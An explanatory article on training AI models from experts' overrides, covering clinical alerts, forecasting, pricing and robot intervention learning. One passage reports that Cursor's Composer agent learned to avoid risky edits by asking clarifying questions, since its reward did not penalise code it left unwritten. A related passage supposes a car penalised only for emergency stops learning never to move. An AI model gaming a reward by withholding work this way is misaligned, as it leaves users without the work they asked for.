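# Training AI models on experts' disagreements with them

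## What does it mean to train a model on experts' disagreements with it?

Many AI models advise a person who makes the final decision. A doctor can prescribe a different drug from the one a model recommends, a planner can change a sales forecast, and a robot's operator can take over the controls. A decision to reject or change what a model recommended or did is called an override. Developers can store overrides and train the next version of the model on them. Whether this improves the model is disputed, because the expert may have known something missing from the model's inputs, or may have been wrong, in which case the new version learns the mistake. Experts will probably continue to produce overrides, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output (cited in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma,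 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*).

### The override record

Take a 67-year-old with heart failure whose blood potassium is 5.6 millimoles per litre, somewhat above the normal range. A model recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, one of a class of drugs that cut the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The doctor looks at the potassium, declines, and prescribes a diuretic instead. Apart from the diuretic, the case combines two examples from Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, a proposal for training clinical models on doctors' overrides. In their scheme the system would log the following:

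| Field | In this case |
|---|---|
| Patient's state | Age 67, heart failure, potassium 5.6 |
| Recommendation | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Response (accept, modify or reject) | Reject |
| Action taken | Diuretic |
| Clinician | The doctor's identity |
| Contract | How the insurer pays the clinic |
| Later outcome | Blank at first; later, for example, whether the patient went into hospital within 90 days |

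The diuretic is the correction, the action the person chooses in place of the model's. "Modify" covers a correction close to the recommendation, such as the same drug at a lower dose. The last field can yield an outcome label, a training target based on what later happened, not on anyone's judgement. The field stays blank if the patient changes insurer or goes to a hospital outside the network.

Real logs contain much less information than this. Hospitals have recorded overrides of simpler software alerts for years, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers millions of them from two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the overridden alerts, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Few typed their own reason, and 68% of those entries were nonsense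 characters.

Developers can misread a log even when it gives proper reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, and in 11 they said they would order a different dose. Most of these doctors were postponing the decision, so a developer who counted each override as a rejection of the treatment would have misread nearly all of them.

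### Four uses of one override

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. The developer treats the diuretic as the right answer for this patient and trains the model to give it. This is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret each form of human feedback as a choice from a set of options by a person who tends to pick the one with the higher reward, where reward is a number for how good the resulting behaviour is. Under this interpretation, treating an action as a demonstration assumes that the person preferred it to everything else she could have done. The doctor in the example probably didn't compare all her options, but disliked the one recommendation she saw and chose a familiar drug. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer who cannot observe the set of options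 may guess it wrongly and then infer the wrong reward.

A developer can also ignore the diuretic and penalise the model for having recommended the SGLT2 inhibitor. This works even when users dismiss a suggestion without offering another. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes this approach for Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits while a programmer types. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

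A penalty marks one action as bad without marking any other as good, so the model may avoid it in ways that nobody wanted. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not punish it for code it had not written. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed the change while monitoring the system and altered the reward, and that the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply. A medical model under the same pressure might learn to answer every hard case with advice to see a specialist.

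The correction can also be used as half of a preference pair, which records only that the doctor preferred the diuretic to the SGLT2 inhibitor for this patient. Another drug could still be better than both. This use requires less of the doctor than imitation does, because she only has to be right about which of the two drugs is better.

Finally, a developer can keep overrides out of training and use them to decide what people should investigate. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, did this at the Mayo Clinic with about 1,500 alerts that follow fixed rules. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One, which warns that a patient's isolation precautions do not match the infection, was overridden much more often from April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic, but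 interviews turned up several causes, including that the organisation had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. A model trained on the same data would have learned to show the alert less often, and the staff might never have found out why overrides had risen.

### From preferences to a reward model

Preference pairs need a rule that connects a choice to a number, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores. For a correction *A* with score $s_A$ and a recommendation *B* with score $s_B$:

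$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the diuretic scores 2 and the SGLT2 inhibitor scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a doctor prefers the diuretic. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

To build a reward model, a developer collects many such pairs and adjusts a network's scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer then trains the policy (the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation) to take actions that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

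The two-stage method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour. When no known reward function lay behind their preferences, the only available test was how well the agent satisfied them. That test is fair when the goal is to satisfy people, which is not quite the goal in medicine. The difference matters because, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a reward model's score represents whatever aspects of a response the judge was using. If doctors reject a drug whenever a patient's potassium is high, the drug's score will fall as potassium rises, whether or not the doctors have good reason to reject it.

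### Two kinds of overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises the quirks of a few experts in a small sample. For example, a doctor might dislike a particular drug or have trained at a hospital with unusual habits, and the model learns these quirks as if they were sound medical practice. Data from more doctors helps, because their quirks differ and tend to cancel out.

A model overfits to opinion when it learns to predict what the judges say and becomes less accurate as a result. In this case, the judges share an error, the model learns it, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

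Suppose doctors estimate a patient's risk on a 100-point scale. Their estimates are 5 points too high on average, and each doctor also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a model learns the average of *n* doctors' estimates, its expected squared error is 25 + 100/*n*. This is 125 with one doctor, 50 with four, and 26 with a hundred, and it never falls below 25 because averaging doesn't remove the error the doctors share.

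A developer can catch ordinary overfitting by testing the model against doctors whose judgements it has not seen. That test will not catch an error that doctors share, because a model that has learned the error will agree with the new doctors, who make it too. To find the error, the developer needs evidence from outside the doctors' opinions, such as outcome labels or a clinical trial.

Singh and colleagues give the example of an experienced internist who rejects an SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6. They treat this as real clinical judgement that ought to change the model, but the worry about potassium may be an error that many doctors share. Trial results mostly weigh against it. *Early administration of SGLT2 inhibitors in hospitalized patients* reports pooled trials of one such drug, empagliflozin, in which 6.1% of patients on the drug had high potassium, against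 7.2% on placebo. *Rethinking Potassium Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* cites a meta-analysis of 49,875 people that found a 16% lower risk of serious high potassium with SGLT2 inhibitors. *Hyperkalaemia in Heart Failure* concludes that no current evidence justifies avoiding these drugs for fear of high potassium.

This doesn't determine what to do for one patient with a potassium of 5.6, whose doctor may sensibly want to lower it first. But if doctors in general withhold the drug for a reason that the trials don't support, training the model on ten thousand more of their overrides will only make it withhold the drug more reliably.

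### Disagreement with a model and disagreement among experts

A separate body of research is also called learning from disagreement. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) shares its main title with the paper by Singh and colleagues, but it surveys what happens when the people who label data disagree with one another. In one of its examples, a photograph's official label is "inside city"; one annotator chose that label and two chose "tall building". Both answers are reasonable. A developer can keep the split by training on soft labels, which here would give one third of the weight to "inside city" and two thirds to "tall building". Uma and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than even the official labels on large datasets with many good judgements per item. On other datasets, a mixture of soft and official labels generally gave the best accuracy.

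Overrides seldom allow this, because the log usually holds only one doctor's response to each patient, and the doctor gave it after seeing the model's answer, which may have pulled her judgement towards it (known as anchoring). Doctors can also all disagree with the model while agreeing with one another, as they do if every doctor refuses the SGLT2 inhibitor. A split among annotators at least shows the developer that a question is hard, but when the doctors are unanimous the developer gets no such sign, even if they are all wrong.

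An expert can also disagree with a model for reasons that have little to do with error on either side. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The model recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient. She may have private information, meaning facts that the model's inputs do not contain, such as that the patient looks stable and has had bad experiences with blood thinners. She may have the same facts as the model but give more weight to the danger of bleeding relative to the danger of the clot. Or the disagreement may be about what the patient values, in which case no later test result could prove either side right.

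A log records the same "reject" in all of these cases. If the doctor compromises on a short course of the drug, a log that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record that properly. Agreement doesn't prove much either, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, because the doctor and the model can both be wrong and each appear to confirm the other.

### Three views of what overrides are worth

Singh and colleagues believe that overrides are among the richest signals in clinical AI. Doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and most people in the field treat this as a sign of failure. When language models are trained, raters typically choose between two answers that a model produced, and nothing that happens later shows which was better. A doctor's correction comes from a trained expert, affects a patient, and may be an option that the model would never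 have proposed. The patient's outcome can then be used to check the correction. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported a validation of the framework, so this is still more an argument than a finding. They also concede that giving the most capable clinicians more weight would amplify any bias those clinicians share.

A less hopeful view is that human judgement limits or distorts the model. If a model is already more accurate than its users when they disagree, training it to match their corrections will on average make it worse. Some philosophers go further and argue that a doctor ought, on evidential grounds, to defer to a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues reject this, partly because they think claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. Much of the disagreement between this view and the more hopeful one is about how often experts are right when they overrule a model and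 whether developers can tell when they are, both of which can be measured.

On the remaining view, agreement is worth some loss of accuracy, because advice that people ignore is useless. This is the argument for a disagreement penalty, a term in the training objective that lowers the model's score when it contradicts its user. Cursor's Tab model, which completes code, shows the possible benefit. After training on users' responses, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users follow. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to dismiss. Code completion is a favourable case, though, because a programmer is close to being the final authority on what she was about to type. Her accepting a suggestion nearly amounts to its being right. Acceptance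 is weaker evidence in medicine, where a patient may do badly on a drug even though the doctor accepted the model's recommendation.

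## When experts overrule a model, how often are they right?

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and experts review every answer, overturning those they think are wrong. The developer then trains the next version on the reviewed answers. Whether these are better labels than the model's own answers depends on the model's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that the reviewers catch, and the share *f* of its correct answers that they wrongly overturn. With only two possible answers, overturning an error always puts the right answer in its place. The mistakes that remain are the errors the reviewers missed and the correct answers they spoiled:

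$$\text{error rate after review} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than *e* only if the reviewers fix more answers than they spoil, so *ec* must exceed (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives a break-even point:

$$e > \frac{f}{c+f}$$

If the model errs less often than this, its own answers are the better labels.

### Why the same reviewers become worse teachers

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both shares for an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Experts gave a low agreement rating to 44% of the errors the researchers had planted among its scores, and to 10% of its correct scores. If a low rating counts as an override, the break-even error rate is 0.10/(0.44 + 0.10), about 18.5%. The table applies these shares to 100 answers from models of different quality.

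| Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 65% |
| 18.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 18.5 | 50% |
| 15 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 19% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. They remove about six errors from the worst model's answers but add about seven to the best model's, because when the model is better, they have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. Even if the model were perfect, they would make a tenth of the labels wrong. If overrides improved an early version of a model, its developer still can't assume that overrides from the same people will improve a later one.

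In practice, the two shares would probably change with the model. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If a better model makes smaller mistakes, experts will catch a smaller share of them, and with a catch rate of 29% the break-even point rises to about 26%. But experts who come to trust a model may overturn fewer of its correct answers. If they catch 44% of errors but overturn only 5% of correct answers, the break-even point falls to about 10%.

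The quality of the trained model also depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes, not just on how many labels are wrong. Training averages out scattered mistakes but not shared ones, so reviewers do more harm if they tend to overturn the same correct answers.

### What the EduPanel experts noticed

The 12 experts came from universities in Taiwan, and all had some teaching experience. They watched 12 videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI judge's scores. In a second round they saw the judge's score and reasoning for each aspect, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They analysed 26 of these, after checking that a viewer could tell from the video alone that the score was wrong.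 The experts knew that the judge could make mistakes, but not that the researchers had changed any scores.

The break-even formula fits this experiment only loosely, because the scores run from 1 to 5 and rejecting a wrong score doesn't automatically supply the right one. The researchers also counted a score as correct if it fell within one point of a reference score, which a single researcher had settled after reading the AI's commentary. This probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is. By this standard, 80 of the 86 unaltered scores were correct, an error rate of 7%. With the measured shares, review would increase the errors from 7 in 100 to about 13. This figure is rough because natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, but 7% is well below break-even.

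The narration in one of the videos says that DNA is copied during prophase I, a stage of cell division, but the copying happens before division begins. EduPanel flagged this error. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A model trained on these experts' labels would have learned to accept the mistake too.

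Dong and colleagues also found that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. They gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time, so these ratings separated good outputs from bad ones fairly well. But experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so the revisions barely separated the two. This is partly because an expert whose own score was already sound had no reason to change it. If an override log had stored only these revisions, the developer would have lost most of what the experts noticed.

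### Optimism in sales forecasts

Businesses have much larger records of people overruling models, and sales figures show fairly quickly who was right. A planner who overrides a forecast chooses a new number, so she can move it in the right direction but too far.

The classic study is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), for which Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help the most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners probably make large changes when they have a definite reason, and small ones when the number merely looks off to them. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute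 to a general bias towards optimism.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million sales forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day of 2019. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes brought the forecast closer to actual sales, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Overall, the planners didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

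Planners showed the same bias toward optimism. They often made large increases, such as doubling a forecast, and these were often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. One plausible reason is that an optimistic planner needs a good reason to cut a forecast deeply. If so, training a model on all the changes together will mostly teach it to forecast too high, because the unreliable overrides are also the more common ones.

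Planners also adjusted forecasts for things the system had already taken into account, such as the weather or a discount. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 tubs of ice cream a day, and the system forecasts 140 because of a coming heatwave. A planner who doesn't know that the forecast already includes the heatwave might raise it to 180. She is right that hot weather increases sales, but her forecast is worse than the system's because it counts the heatwave twice.

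This may partly explain why planners helped at three of the four older companies but not at the retailer. Planners can improve a forecast by accounting for the weather, but they have less to fix if the system already includes it. That would fit the break-even argument, although the companies also differed in what they sold and how they worked, so the comparison can't show that better software caused the difference.

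Some overrides may reflect the planner's attitude to AI more than the forecast itself. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers make larger changes after a forecasting error if they believe the forecast came from AI rather than a traditional model, even when the two perform identically. A company could therefore record different overrides after changing only the name of its software.

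### What merchants knew about new products

Planners do better when they have private information. According to KLU, when planners at the European retailer knew about a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that their changes would help rose to more than 70%.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car parts retailer whose algorithm recommended removing poorly selling parts from particular stores. The retailer's merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations, choosing to keep the parts on the shelves. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports that for 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

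Profitability was 5.77% lower overall in the stores that followed the merchants' overrides, but more than 23% higher for products new to the market. The overall figure was lower because the merchants did worse than the algorithm on established and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers think this is because a new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, who buys them from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see early which parts are failing. The merchants talk to these manufacturers all the time. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, these conversations add much less, and the algorithm has plenty of data.

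A model trained on all of these overrides would learn to keep too many old parts. A model trained only on overrides of new parts would have a better chance of learning something true, but perhaps not much. Private information makes an override more likely to be right but also harder to learn from. Suppose a merchant keeps a part because a supplier has told her that dealers are ordering it. The conversation isn't in the model's inputs, so the model can learn only that merchants tend to keep new parts, not which ones are worth keeping.

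Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, report a field experiment on about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sells through a large Chinese online retailer. People improved the AI's forecasts most when the forecast was long-range and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when it covered a short period and uncertainty was high. The second result is plausible because an unpredictable market gives a planner many reasons to change a forecast without necessarily giving her any information the model lacks.

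### Accuracy and profit

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into an algorithm for managing stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software.

The merchants in the two experiments were overruling different things. Kesavan and Kushwaha's merchants had the final say on whether a part stayed in a store, and they used it to keep parts that the algorithm would have removed. Those overrides were optimistic, and the forecasting studies also found people least reliable in that direction. In the later experiment, the merchants changed an estimate, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold. That arrangement may have captured what the merchants knew while limiting the harm they could do, but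 nobody has tested whether it explains the difference.

The later experiment also measured accuracy and profit, and found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. Suppose a part earns $40 when it sells and costs $4 to store when it doesn't. The model forecasts sales of three, a merchant raises this to six, and four customers come in. The model's forecast was off by one and the merchant's by two. But if the shop stocks exactly the number forecast, stocking three loses a $40 sale, while stocking six costs only $8 in storage. Customers for car parts seldom wait for a back order, so a merchant who errs on the high side may be helping the business.

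A developer would label this override a mistake if they checked it against sales, but a success if they checked it against profit. Some of the optimism in the forecasting studies may likewise have been a sensible precaution against empty shelves. That can't explain all of the optimism, since Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit and the merchants still lost money on most products.

### Which overrides the company tested

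Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, ran two experiments on its managers' pricing decisions and got very different results. An algorithm sets a weekly discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower the price, and their discount is the same in every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when the company secretly blocked these overrides for a random group of products.

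To limit the risk to the business, they began with overrides that they expected to do badly. They ranked all the overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, and experimented only on the bottom half. The experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit at the managers' prices was probably small, as part of the sample would have made a loss.

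The second experiment blocked every override, regardless of rank, on about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Among products with attempted overrides, blocking raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%, but had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, although that increase could have been due to chance.

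The first experiment made Zalando's managers look worse because the researchers had deliberately chosen their worst decisions. Someone who saw only that experiment might have concluded that Zalando should stop its managers from changing prices. Other estimates of how often experts are right also depend on which decisions are reviewed. For example, a hospital that reviews only the overrides followed by complaints will find that its experts were right less often than one that reviews a random sample.

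Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and blocking those cuts in the first experiment reduced sales by 65%. The unsold clothes may have needed even larger discounts later.

Huelden and colleagues suggest two reasons why the overrides varied so much in quality. The first is that managers know about new fashions before these appear in the data, but ignore differences in local demand when they set one discount for every country. The second is that the algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, which managers can exceed. When a manager makes a profitable price cut that these limits ruled out, the algorithm's forecast may already have supported it. In that case, the company would do better to loosen the limit than to retrain the forecast, much as the Mayo Clinic needed to investigate its isolation alert.

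If a company can predict which overrides are good, it doesn't have to accept or reject all of them. Using about 1.1 million transactions from a European retailer, Chen, Jain and Karamshetty (2023), in *Algorithm-Human-Algorithm*, built a method that evaluates each change to a forecast separately. On data not used to build it, the method chose the best available forecast in 14% more cases than a fixed rule of always allowing or always forbidding changes to a given product in a given shop. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, proposes using such predictions to warn the planner before she makes a change, so she can reconsider.

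A developer could use the same predictions to decide which overrides to train on. But a filter built from the model's own forecasts could throw out overrides that rest on facts the model lacks, because these look most mistaken when judged by those forecasts. Zalando's ranking did pick out profitable overrides, so such filters can still be useful, but a developer should let some low-ranked overrides through at random and check how they turn out.

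### Using the expert's judgement as an input

Integrative judgment learning combines the expert's judgment with the model's forecast. A planner changes the forecast as usual, but the system treats her change as another piece of evidence instead of replacing the model's number with hers. It learns from past sales how much weight to give her change.

The method appears in Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, alongside a new variant of their own. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application that includes text from the same research, explains that it uses linear regression. In a simplified form:

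$$\text{final forecast} = a + b \times \text{model's forecast} + w \times \text{planner's change}$$

The developer chooses *a*, *b* and *w* to bring the final forecasts as close as possible to past sales. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and that when a planner has changed a forecast, sales have on average been only a quarter of the way from the model's forecast to hers. Then *w* will be 0.25, so if the model now forecasts 100 and she raises it to 140, the system will forecast 110. *w* would be close to 1 if her changes had usually been right, and close to 0 if they had not helped to predict sales.

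Here the system's target is what the shop actually sold, an outcome label, so it learns to measure and correct the planner's optimism. In imitation learning, the target would be her 140, and the system would learn to repeat that optimism. The method improves her overrides, but she still has to supply what she knows each week.

A single weight *w* would treat increases and cuts alike, even though at the European retailer large increases were often wrong and large cuts were usually better. A developer could fit separate weights for increases and cuts, or for new and old products, if there were enough past changes of each kind.

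In the new variant, human-guided learning, the planner tells the system only that something unusual is going to happen, such as a promotion, and the system estimates the effect from similar past events. Brau and colleagues argue that people are good at noticing events and judging how large their effects could be, but poor at allowing for how likely those effects are. For example, an event with a 10% chance of adding 100 sales should raise the forecast by 10, but a planner who has just heard exciting news from a customer may add nearly 100. Because the system needs past examples, flagging an event is little help when it is the first of its kind.

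Brau and colleagues compared the methods in a laboratory experiment and on data from a retailer. Human-guided learning was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast directly, averaging the two forecasts, or correcting people's forecasts for past bias. It performed about as well as integrative judgment learning, and better in some circumstances. The University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* says that the retailer's data covered more than 3 million events and that the most accurate method can vary from case to case.

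The conditions in both tests favoured human judgement. In the laboratory, sales followed a steady upward trend with occasional large jumps, and the participants had information about the jumps that the model lacked. The field data came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when planners knew a great deal that the retailer's model didn't include. In a more ordinary year the gains might be smaller, though the system would also learn to give unhelpful changes less weight.

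The patent application describes a related method and contains some evidence that even a crude record of overrides is useful. It covers about 1.9 million weekly forecasts, of which people changed about 577,000. The researchers told their system only whether someone had changed a forecast, not by how much or in which direction. Products sold about 1.4 more units in weeks when someone had made a change, after allowing for the model's forecast, the previous week's sales and other factors. The people who made the changes had evidently noticed something, whether or not their own forecasts were accurate.

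## Should a model copy the correction, or learn only that it was overruled?

An expert who is right to reject a model's action may still put something mediocre in its place. A developer can train the model to copy the correction, or teach it only that its own action was bad. The better choice depends largely on whether the expert is better at acting or at judging. Robotics has the most direct evidence, because researchers have trained robots in both ways on the same tasks and can see within minutes whether a robot succeeds.

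People usually override a robot by intervening. A person watches the robot, takes over the controls when she dislikes what it is doing, steers for a few seconds and hands control back. The log records both when she took over and how she steered.

### Copying the expert

Imitation learning from recorded demonstrations alone often fails on long tasks. Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who never drifts onto the verge. The recordings then contain no examples of steering back from it. Sooner or later the car makes a small steering error and reaches a position that isn't in the recordings. It steers worse there, and ends up in a position even less like them.

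A rough calculation shows how the damage grows. Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step in familiar situations, and that after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of *T* steps, an error at the first step spoils *T* steps, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then roughly

$$0.001 \times \big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx 0.001 \times \frac{T^2}{2}$$

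This is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the errors. If the policy instead kept its 0.1% error rate wherever it ended up, the expected number would be 0.001 × *T*, which would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method from 2011 that aims to replace the quadratic growth with linear growth. It works in rounds:

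1. The developer trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the developer records the situations it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and goes back to step 2.

When the car in the driving example drifts onto the verge, the expert labels that position with the steering movement that would bring it back, which gives the next policy an example to follow. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF* that error now grows linearly because the training data come from situations the policy itself gets into. The expert must also be able to recover from those situations without much loss of performance, so a label would not help if the car had already gone over a cliff.

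Labelling after the fact is awkward for driving and robotics. An expert looking at a still image of a road can't easily tell how far she would have turned the wheel. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot live and takes over when it does something she dislikes. The developer then trains the policy on the actions she took while in control.

Both methods count any departure from the expert's action as an error, whether or not her action was good, so their guarantee is relative to her performance. If she does the task badly, a policy that follows her perfectly will too. This matters in practice because, as Luo and colleagues point out, people who steer a robot by remote control seldom move it as gracefully and dexterously as a well-tuned automatic controller would.

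### Learning from the moment of intervention

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to drive towards obstacles and brake at the last moment. She was right that something had gone wrong, but the car would do better to learn to avoid situations that call for an emergency stop.

The RLIF method uses only the expert's decision to intervene. The action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Nobody has to define a reward for completing the task. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy, or way of behaving, that collects the most reward by leading to as few interventions as possible.

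The penalty applies to one action but also affects earlier ones, because the algorithm values each action by the rewards that follow it. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 0.9, an action ten steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.9¹⁰, or about −0.35. If slowing down then would have avoided the intervention, slowing down has a value of 0. The car therefore learns to slow down early, although the driver never demonstrated this. RLIF also keeps her braking in the data, but only as another example of an action and its consequences.

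A penalty alone can teach a system to avoid acting, as happened with Cursor's coding agent. For example, a car penalized only for emergency stops can avoid the penalty by never moving. RLIF prevents this only if the person also intervenes when the robot is doing nothing useful.

### What the two methods guarantee

Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the average total reward that the trained policy earns on the real task, and $V^{*}$ the most that any policy could earn. $V^{\text{exp}}$ is what the expert earns when she acts herself. $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the reference policy, the standard of behaviour by which she judges the robot. Then:

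$$\text{DAgger:}\quad V^{*} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \big(V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}\big) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\text{RLIF:}\quad V^{*} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \min\big\{V^{*} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}\big\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

A policy trained with DAgger falls short of the best policy by no more than the expert does, plus an allowance. A policy trained with RLIF falls short by no more than the expert's actions or the reference policy she judges by, whichever is better, plus an allowance. In the allowance, δ is how much worse than the expert's action the robot's action must be before she steps in, and ε is how often the trained policy acts differently from her. For RLIF, ε is the larger of the rates at which the trained policy disagrees with her actions and with the reference policy.

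Suppose the best possible score is 100. The expert scores 15 when she takes the controls, but she judges the robot by a standard that would score 95. If we ignore the allowance, DAgger could fall 85 points short of the best score, and RLIF only 5.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but their formulas don't establish this. Each formula only limits how badly a method can do, and the method with the worse limit may still do better in practice. The proof for RLIF also relies on a stronger claim, that the policy's value lies within the allowance of both $V^{\text{exp}}$ and $V^{\text{ref}}$. If these are 15 and 95, the allowance must be at least 40 for any policy to be that close to both, which raises the guaranteed maximum shortfall from 5 to 45. The theory is therefore weakest when the expert's judgement is far better than her skill. RLIF was designed for that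 situation, so the case for it rests mostly on experiments.

### Simulated experts with good judgement and poor skill

In most of these experiments the experts were programs, so Luo and colleagues could choose how skilled they were. Each expert used a policy to act and a separate value function to decide when to step in. The value function was a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. If its estimate for the expert's action was clearly higher than for the robot's, the expert took over about 95% of the time. Otherwise it took over about 5% of the time.

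The experiments used three simulated tasks. In adroit-pen, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a target position. In the other two, a two-legged figure walks and a one-legged figure hops. The pen scores are success rates. For walking and hopping, a reference expert scores 100 and a 20% expert scores about 20.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
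|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 36 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
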